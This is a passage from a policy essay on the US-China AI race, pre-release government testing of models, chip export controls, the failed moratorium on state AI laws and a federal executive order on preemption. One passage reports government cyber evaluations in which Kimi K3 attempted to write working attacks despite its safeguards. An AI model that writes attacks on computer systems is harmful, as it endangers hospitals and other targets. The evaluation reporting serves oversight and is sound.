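Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, even without meaning to. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes work by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which DeepSeek's own results implied was about two months behind. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known public set of science questions, close to the 96 per cent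 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 46 per cent on a largely private set of reasoning puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 79.

CAISI combined its test results using a method from exam marking. The method gives each model an ability score θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty should therefore solve it half the time. CAISI fits all the scores together and compares the American and Chinese trends. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the possibility that CAISI, a Commerce Department office, found what its superiors wanted. It notes that CAISI showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. However, CAISI had committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

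Estimates of America's lead over China shrank after the release of Kimi K3. Until then, American executives and officials had taken comfort in a gap of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, then estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute.

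Kimi K3 did less well in government tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models got past step 28. In a separate test on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks. The strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3 is evidently near the frontier at designing web pages but well behind it at breaking into computers, so a single number for the American lead leaves out large differences between skills.

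Percentages are even less reliable. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on another set of tests in October. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, 28 per cent lower than the best American model's 65. None of these percentages measures how long China would need to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026) suggested that the gap might be growing to as much as nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to copy American models.

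Sacks's estimate of China's lag has also changed. In June 2025 he said China was "maybe" three to six months behind (Alper, 2025). A year later he said six to nine months. Within weeks of that second estimate, he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" (The Next Web, 2026). A longer US lead should allow for more delay, but he gave the same advice on regulation each time.

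### What a review would cost

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order that would have set up voluntary government tests of new models 90 days before release. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, quotes his explanation that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a version with 30 days two weeks later. If every day of review cost a full day of the lead, the two periods would use up these shares of it:

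| Length of the lead | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (270 days) | 11% | 33% |
| 6 months (180 days) | 17% | 50% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 25% | 75% |

On these assumptions, a 30-day review is acceptable even with a short lead. A 90-day review would be a serious setback, though it would not use up the whole lead.

A review would probably slow companies less than that, because delaying one model's release need not delay the development of the next. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and gives it to the government for a 30-day review. Its researchers can start on the next model on 2 March, with the same computers, and can use the finished model in their work. The public gets the first model on 31 March. Each later model also comes out 30 days late, but the delays don't add up, so the tenth is 30 days late rather than 300. If the company would have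 spent three of those weeks on its own safety tests anyway, the government can test at the same time, which shortens the delay.

The company still waits a month longer for the revenue that pays for its next training run, and for user complaints that would help it improve the model. Its engineers also have to spend time answering officials. If officials can refuse a release, the review could last much longer than its official length, which is what Sacks fears from an approval agency. And if AI strengthens a country mainly by being used, hospitals and manufacturers lose a month of using the new model. A rule about public release doesn't have to stop the Defense Department from using it early, though.

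Delaying American releases may also slow China down. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, a later American release postpones part of the Chinese response, because a Chinese company can't start copying a model until it gains access.

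Other rules would burden AI developers more or less than a review would. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time but causes no delay unless it reveals a problem. A state law against deepfakes in election advertising doesn't slow the training of a frontier model, though it would presumably count towards Sacks's 1,200. The speed limit on AI's self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would slow development itself, so Sacks's argument is strong in that case, unless China accepted a similar limit.

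### China already regulates its AI companies

Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the argument about falling behind overlooks China's own regulation. The Chinese government began regulating AI seriously in 2021 and has since issued more than half a dozen binding national rules. The most important dates from 2023 and covers generative AI. Developers must screen their training data, and they must register and test their models before offering them to the public. In the tests, they ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be "correct".

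The tests slowed companies down at first. Some waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet over the same period, Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones.

This is good evidence that an AI industry can survive regulation much heavier than anything Washington has adopted, though Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without it. Sheehan says engineers, researchers and capital matter far more than policy, but he also thinks it helped that Beijing wrote narrow rules and adjusted them often, so officials learned how the technology worked. If he is right about talent and capital, America's advantage is fairly secure, with private AI investment of $285.9 billion according to figures reported by Caixin Global.

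China's rules are weaker evidence of restraint. The government wrote the 2023 rule mainly to protect its censorship, and the rule exempts research and development that doesn't reach the public. A model can pass by giving the approved account of Chinese politics and still help somebody attack a hospital's computers. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write working attacks. As Axios pointed out, American regulators can't directly prevent a Chinese company from publishing its weights. So Sacks has a point when he says the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". American rules can delay the spread of a dangerous ability from American companies, but a foreign model may eventually have it too.

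According to UK AISI, if open models reach today's best hacking ability in four to seven months, defenders who get early access to the closed models have that long to repair their systems. A month of testing before release would give them a little more warning.

It is harder to say whether China would accept limits on dangerous abilities, because Washington has hardly tried to negotiate any. Chinese officials have publicly warned that AI threatens security and governance, according to The Korea Times. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it doesn't oblige them to test or delay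 a model. China's willingness to talk is some evidence that it might reciprocate if the United States accepted limits. To learn more, the United States would have to propose a limit that both countries could check, perhaps starting with the large data centres where companies train their models.

### Selling chips to the rival

Critics find the argument hard to reconcile with the administration's decisions on chips. In June 2025, after Sacks said in a speech that China was three to six months behind the United States in AI, the White House explained that he had meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. By that estimate, America's lead was larger in chips than in models. Yet PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reported that Sacks played down the need to regulate American chips to prevent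 smuggling in the same speech.

The administration had already begun loosening the controls. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it dropped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. In July it let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Nvidia had designed that chip to satisfy earlier restrictions. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

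Officials reply that selling chips to China is part of winning, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia abroad. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The end of the diffusion rule fits this strategy well, since Washington already restricted sales to China and the rule would mostly have affected sales to other countries.

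The H200 decision is harder to defend. Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else, and they can use them to train models whether or not they become dependent on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware compared Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200 and found that the American chip could do about 25 times as many calculations per second at the lowest precision. Chinese developers would also become dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing allowed it. DeepSeek has been moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, perhaps because of American controls, though it may have done so anyway.

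On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for chip sales to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals had therefore done little by May either to speed up Chinese AI or to keep China dependent. But they do show that officials were willing to risk part of the American lead for a commercial strategy while saying the lead was too small to allow regulation.

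On 16 November, however, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls with an interim rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. If the gap does grow from Mozilla's September estimate of about four months to nine, tighter control of chips and copying will have added about five months to the lead, more than even a 90-day review could remove.

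The administration had also risked losing export customers earlier that year. Its June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Fable 5 gave companies abroad a reason to try GLM-5.2, as the Hindustan Times article observes. Anyone who wants the world to depend on American AI should worry about that effect as much as about a testing rule.

### When the race itself is the danger

Sacks treats losing to China as the outcome to avoid. Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think racing makes it more likely, because rivals have reason to cut their testing short. Each country's racing can push the other to take more risks, even if neither wants a disaster.

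Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping tests raises America's chance of staying ahead from 50 to 60 per cent, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 3 per cent. The gain of 10 percentage points is five times the added risk of 2 points, so skipping tests is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as falling behind. Someone whose worst case is an expensive cyberattack might accept that, but very few people would if the worst case were human extinction. If China skips its tests for the same reason, America's chance of staying ahead may fall back to 50 per cent, with the risk of catastrophe still higher than before.

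The China argument therefore depends on a view of existential risk, at least when people use it to oppose short tests. The *All-In* speaker who gave China a 30 per cent chance of winning, and put existential risk lower, compared only how likely the two outcomes were, but he also needed to compare how bad they would be.

The best answer to this worry is Sacks's point that China would carry on if America paused. Somebody else might then build the dangerous system a few months later, with weaker safeguards and less public scrutiny. A country needs a clear lead over its rival before it can be careful. Amodei accepts much of this argument, though he asks for stricter rules.

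That is a strong argument against America stopping alone, but a much weaker one against testing. It rests partly on the idea that a lead gives developers time to be careful, and a month of tests is one way to use that time. It is also a reason for strict controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead without requiring American companies to test any less.

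## Why did the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws fail?

Congress had already rejected one plan to stop state AI laws when Sacks warned at Davos about the prospect of 1,200 of them. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, which offered no federal protections to replace the state laws it would have blocked. Republican leaders also needed almost every vote in their party to pass the rest of the bill.

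### From a "learning period" to a ten-year ban

The idea for the moratorium came from Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), a statement to a congressional committee, Thierer asked for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. He also wanted Congress to override burdensome state and local rules, and objected to regulation based on "hypotheticals and worst-case thinking".

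Thierer (2025) took the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the following April in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*. He argued that a pause would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and give officials time to find out which problems needed new rules. At a minimum, he wrote, it should stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, as California's SB 1047 would have done. One precedent he cited was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a temporary ban on certain state taxes that Congress made permanent in 2016. This example suggests that such a pause can work, but also that it may become permanent.

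The committee published its own version late on Sunday 11 May. According to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*, technology executives had asked Congress a month earlier to prevent states from writing their own AI rules. Thierer had wanted to restrain new regulation at every level of government, whereas the committee's text left federal agencies free to act and suspended state laws already in force.

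The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 24 on 14 May, National Law Review reported, and the full House passed it eight days later by 215 to 214. Few members had paid much attention to the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later wrote that she would have voted against the bill if she had known the clause was in it, according to RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025). Given the one-vote margin, her opposition alone could have defeated the bill when it came back from the Senate.

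### What the House text would have frozen

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' version of *H.R. 1* would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws during that time.

The moratorium's definitions were very broad. An AI system was any tool, hardware or data system that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process that used machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that could "materially influence or replace human decision making". A bank's credit score would meet that definition even if statisticians had designed it in the 1990s.

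One of the moratorium's two exceptions protected any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the vote, along with the words about interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The other exception covered laws that passed three tests:

- The law's main purpose and effect had to be to help people deploy AI, or to simplify procedures such as permits in a way that did so.
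- It could place no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed the same requirement or the state treated comparable software in the same way.
- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable software.

*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), a guide by two supporters of the ban, presents these tests as separate ways for a law to survive. On that reading, a general consumer-protection law was safe because it treated AI like everything else. But the House text joined the tests with "and", so a law had to pass all of them, and hardly any consumer-protection law would have passed the one that required its purpose to be helping people deploy AI. A court might well have decided that a general law didn't regulate AI and so didn't need an exception. Still, a company sued under such a law would have had a new argument, that the moratorium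 blocked the state from enforcing it.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated a list of state laws she thought the ban would affect. One was Colorado's AI Act, then due to take effect in February 2026, which requires developers and users of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Because this duty applies only to AI and carries no criminal penalty, Colorado could not have enforced it under the ban. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, but would have had to prove discrimination without the records that the AI Act makes companies keep.

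Washington State lets people sue when somebody shares a fabricated sexual image of them. Cantwell explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that under the moratorium, states could still have prosecuted people for spreading such images, but victims would probably have lost the right to sue over AI-generated ones. She acknowledged that a court might let Washington's law stand.

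It was harder to tell whether the ban would cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice from imitation. The act covers both real recordings and simulations, which supports the argument that it treats AI no worse than other technology. But Tennessee passed it in response to AI, and Cantwell thought the ban might apply to it. Tennessee has a large music industry, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, became the most important person in the fight over the ban.

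### How the Senate's budget rules changed the ban

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and reach a final vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by a simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps other subjects out of such bills. If the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, finds that a provision breaks the rule, its supporters need 60 votes to keep it in the bill.

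A ban on enforcing state laws doesn't obviously belong in a budget bill. Under the Byrd rule, a provision can fail if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if the change it makes is "merely incidental" to another aim. Supporters pointed out that the House clause came with $500 million for AI and new computer systems at the Commerce Department, but the department could have spent that money whether or not Colorado enforced its AI Act.

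Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, got round the problem by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His 5 June text used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to bring fast internet to places without it. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) puts the programme at $42.45 billion and says the bill would have added $500 million. A state that took the money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

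The parliamentarian accepted this version on 21 June, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. Axios (2025) attributed the ruling to official estimates that parts of the section would slightly affect the budget. Cruz's committee began calling the ban a "temporary pause".

Cruz and Democrats disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing the moratorium. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, while Democrats thought states could lose all their BEAD money. The parliamentarian reopened her review and, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), approved the provision on 27 June so long as the condition applied only to the new money. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers who analysed the text that week, thought a court would most likely read the condition as covering the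 full $42.45 billion. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about this on the last day of the debate.

Split evenly among fifty states, the new fund would have given each state $10 million, and the whole programme would have given each about $850 million. Few governors would give up a law they cared about for $10 million, but most would think hard about doing so for $850 million, particularly in states where many people live far from a fast connection.

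| Version | Length of the freeze | What a state risked by enforcing its AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, 22 May | 10 years | Courts would block enforcement |
| Cruz's text, 5 June | 10 years | BEAD money, possibly its full share of $42.45 billion |
| After the ruling of 27 June | 10 years | Its share of a new $500 million; critics said the wording still reached the rest |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, end of June | 5 years | The same kind of funding condition, with more laws exempt |

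The budget rules left Cruz to choose between two flawed conditions on broadband money. A condition on all of the money could have pushed nearly every state to comply, but senators from rural states had good reason to vote against it. Limiting the condition to the $500 million would have put little state funding at risk, but California and New York could have turned down the money and kept regulating. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee called the fund "new, optional" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a release of supporters' statements. Because states could opt out, the ban could not have produced the single national market that its supporters wanted.

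### The case for the ban

Supporters said that AI companies could not work under fifty sets of rules. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed senators to keep the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz supported it on behalf of startups. In his comments, Thierer quotes a leading venture capital firm, which warned that large companies might manage the complexity but that it would "cripple Little Tech", a term Andreessen and Horowitz had popularized. Sacks supported the moratorium from the White House and, like Cruz, argued that state rules would help China.

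They usually called the problem a "patchwork" and cited the number of bills as support. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, calculated in May that legislators were introducing almost eight a day. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, later counted 1,134 state AI bills in all of 2025.

Companies have to obey only the bills that pass. CCIA counted 131 of those, about one in nine, or fewer than three per state. Complying is easier than even that number suggests, because many state AI laws place no duty on developers. For example, Cantwell's list includes a New York law that requires state agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, which creates no compliance costs for a startup in Texas.

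Thierer also found that state bills used terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" with different meanings, and that many of them defined AI itself differently. These inconsistencies are better evidence than the counts. A small company that sells hiring software in twenty states might have to write several different assessments of the same product. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a law he was approving, yet he worried about this when he signed the state's AI Act in 2024 and asked Congress for a national law.

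The argument is weaker for frontier models. Frazier and Thierer cited two bills, in New York and Illinois, that would require safety reports and outside audits, and said the costs would add up for smaller laboratories. But the New York bill, as legislators passed it that June, applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A company of that size can write one safety plan that satisfies the strictest state and publish it everywhere, unless two states have conflicting requirements.

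The House text would also have blocked states from enforcing AI laws that didn't conflict with one another. Even if all fifty had adopted the same law, none could have enforced it. Supporters who wanted uniform rules could have asked Congress to write some. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes the ban as a way to give Congress time to do that, but the clause didn't require Congress to pass anything during the ten years.

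In November 2025, after the Senate vote, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that he expected from faster use of AI, and the whole estimate depended on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

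The estimate holds only if state laws slow the adoption of AI, faster adoption raises output, and the government collects tax on the difference. Federal revenue is usually about 17 per cent of national output, so an extra $561 billion implies roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output. AI might produce gains of that size, but CCIA attributes them to the absence of state laws, and economists have very little evidence on how much those laws slow adoption. If the true effect were a tenth of what CCIA assumed, the extra revenue would fall to about $56 billion.

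Supporters also cited the 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, and the federal standards for medicines and medical devices that displace many state ones. But federal regulators still strictly oversee safety in those industries. Frontier models needed no approval in 2025, and Trump had just ended the requirement to report safety tests. The 1990s internet laws are a closer parallel because Congress restrained the states without creating a federal internet agency.

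### The opposition on the right and left

State officials objected first to losing their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and seventeen Republican governors followed at the end of June. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* summarises their concern as losing any means to deal with local problems. Many states, including Republican ones such as Utah and Tennessee, had AI laws they wanted to keep.

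Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, feared that the moratorium would stop states from acting against chatbots that harmed children. Cruz's committee replied that its text preserved "tech-neutral" laws on child safety and sexual abuse material. That exception covered laws that applied to every website, but not laws written specifically for AI companions, which a state might want because a program that poses as a friend raises problems that a website doesn't.

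More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, signed an open letter arguing that the moratorium would let companies cause untold social harm without consequences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the ban a gift to the technology industry. This criticism overlooks Frazier and Thierer's point that fraud, civil rights and product liability laws would still apply. Companies would have kept many of their existing duties, but states couldn't have added new ones to address problems that the old laws miss.

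Republican opponents mattered more, because their party controlled both chambers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that states should be free to try different rules. Steve Bannon, already one of Sacks's loudest critics, campaigned against the moratorium from the populist right, where many people distrust large technology companies and think they censor conservatives. In Paris, Vance had presented light regulation as a protection against censorship, but populists like Bannon thought AI companies were the more likely censors and wanted Republican states to be able to restrain them.

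The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the loss of Republican support decisive, and notes that the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, turned against the moratorium alongside the governors. Caucus members also objected to the bill's cost, so the AI clause gave them one more reason to oppose it.

### How much existential risk mattered

The argument over the moratorium was mostly about children, artists, elections, broadband and the powers of the states. Cantwell's four-page list of threatened laws includes rules on rents, facial recognition and political advertising. It includes no laws about catastrophic risk, and no state had one in force in early June 2025.

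People who worried about such risks did take part. AI safety advocates were among the first critics of the committee's draft, according to Accounting Today. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) compared the House and Senate texts for lawmakers, and Arnold and Bullock's memo concerned the wording of the broadband condition. Consumer advocates and senators could use this work without believing in rogue AI.

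Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the argument about risk most directly, writing in the New York Times in June that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly. He proposed a federal rule that would make frontier developers publish how they test their models. Greene similarly wrote that it was dangerous to prevent states from regulating AI when nobody knew what it would be able to do in ten years.

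People's views of existential risk most affect how they judge the ban's length. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast of extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027 would expect most of the danger to arrive before the ban ended in 2035. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology can treat the ten years as a chance to learn, as Thierer did. Congress could have passed a federal safety law at any time during the ban, so a worried person who trusted it to act might still have accepted the ban, though Congress's inaction so far made that trust hard to justify.

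In his papers, Thierer put frontier safety laws at the top of the list of things a moratorium should prevent, so stopping them was part of the purpose from the start. But he also wanted to stop Colorado's discrimination law, which has nothing to do with extinction, and he would presumably have supported the ban even if nobody had proposed SB 1047. His dismissal of worst-case thinking made it easier to include frontier models, and his general dislike of early regulation explains the rest of his support for the ban.

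The moratorium's defeat had its clearest effect on the regulation of catastrophic risk in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. The House version would have made that requirement unenforceable. Under Cruz's version, California could have kept it only by giving up federal money.

### The five-year deal and the vote

Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and had spent years on a bill about children's safety online. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years. Their text also exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

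That condition undid much of the exemption. A company could have argued that almost any duty to protect children from its chatbot was a disproportionate burden, and a state could not have been sure of its broadband money until it won in court. Child-safety advocates and other opponents immediately attacked the wording.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday 30 June. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her statement, which said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Until Congress passed her Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that she, Cantwell, Susan Collins of Maine and Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed deleting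 the ban that evening.

The amendment needed 51 votes, and the Democrats and their allies had 47. Blackburn and Collins brought the total to 49. Hawley had opposed the ban for weeks, so about one more senator would have guaranteed Cruz's defeat. Cruz sided with Blackburn and said that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. He blamed "outside interests" for wrecking a compromise that, he said, Trump had supported.

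The Senate voted on the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The 99 votes against the ban overstate the opposition to it, since one of them was Cruz's own. Once the ban had clearly lost, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it and angering their governors. Party leaders probably didn't fight harder because the ban wasn't worth the risk of losing the whole bill, which was Trump's main legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and the House then accepted it by 218 to 214. One more Republican vote against the bill in the Senate could have defeated it.

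The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concludes that the ban failed because of how Cruz had to write it for the budget procedure, and that senators had not turned against preemption in general. This seems only half right, because although the broadband condition created a new objection, Greene, Hawley and the attorneys general had already objected to the House version, which had no such condition. Blackburn's statement suggests a simpler reason, that Congress had not first passed the federal laws she wanted. With those laws in place, she would apparently have accepted limits on the states.

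### The defence bill

Cruz promised to bring the ban back and in September 2025 published a framework for federal AI law. In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, suggested adding preemption to the defence bill, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard the same week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and leaders often attach unrelated measures to it because few members want to vote against the armed forces.

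The defence bill isn't subject to the Byrd rule, so Republicans no longer had to present preemption as a budget measure. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so they had to win over at least seven Democrats, who wanted federal safeguards in return. Republicans had published no text that offered any. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) attributes the renewed push to "conservative ideology, cash, and China" and reports strong opposition, including from Republican state leaders. In early December, Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the best place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

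The White House had also been drafting an executive order that would use the president's own powers against state AI laws, and the draft leaked while Congress was still discussing the defence bill. Trump announced on 8 December that the order was coming and signed it three days later.

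## Can the White House override state AI laws without Congress?

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it binds states or companies only where a statute gives the president that power. No statute gave Trump the power to strike down state AI laws, so they all stayed in force when he signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium.

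To override a state law, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make it, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Trump used the order to pursue all three and to threaten to withhold federal money.

| Step | Who had to act | Deadline | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue states over their AI laws | Justice Department | Task force by 10 January 2026 | Task force set up on 9 January; Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled |
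| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no list by early April |
| Deny broadband money to the listed states | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No guidance on this money by 30 September |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Still waiting for the list in early April |
| Explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Statement proposed on 1 July |
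| Recommend a law to Congress | Sacks and Kratsios | None | Framework published in March |

### What changed between the draft and the signed order

On 18 November 2025 Trump complained on his social network that "overregulation by the States" was threatening the growth AI had brought. The White House circulated a draft order the next day (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The draft leaked at once, and Bullock (2025, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*) thought Trump might sign it that Friday. Instead the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered the defence bill (DLA Piper, 2025, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*).

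The order's measures barely changed over the next three weeks, but the stated reasons for them did. A LessWrong post, *Rumored Trump EO*, preserves the draft. In it, Trump would have said that California's SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk, and blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had accused Anthropic in almost the same words a month earlier. Neither passage appears in the signed order, which the Federal Register published on 16 December. The only state law it criticises by name is Colorado's.

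The deleted sentences are unusually direct evidence that somebody in the White House wanted to stop a state safety law because he thought the danger was imaginary. The wording suggests it was Sacks, though others there could have borrowed his phrases. In the signed order, Trump objected instead to fifty sets of rules, ideological bias, and states regulating beyond their borders. Someone could share all three objections and still think catastrophe quite likely.

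Trump also added promises that the eventual national framework would protect children, copyright and communities, the issues over which Republicans had abandoned the moratorium. Sacks and Kratsios could not recommend that Congress override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on how states buy and use AI. These exemptions limit only their recommendation, and nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law.

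According to a summary of the draft order seen by Axios (*White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*, 2025), Sacks would be involved in most of the work it assigned to agencies. The signed order gives the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, his post at the time, a role in every measure except the broadband condition. The advisor is mostly consulted, while the attorney general, the commerce secretary and the heads of the two commissions make the decisions. Sacks shared the drafting of the legislative recommendation with Kratsios, and it was finished before he left the post on 26 March 2026. By then the Commerce Department and the FTC had both missed their deadlines.

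### Suing the states

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. Trump suggested two main grounds for these challenges: that a law conflicts with existing federal regulations, or that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The first ground has little basis, since the federal government has hardly any regulations on AI models for a state law to conflict with.

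A second legal argument relies on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that, even without a federal law, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. An AI company in Texas that sells to Californians might argue that California is in effect regulating Texas, because the company trains one model for the whole country and a California rule on training or testing affects that model everywhere it is sold.

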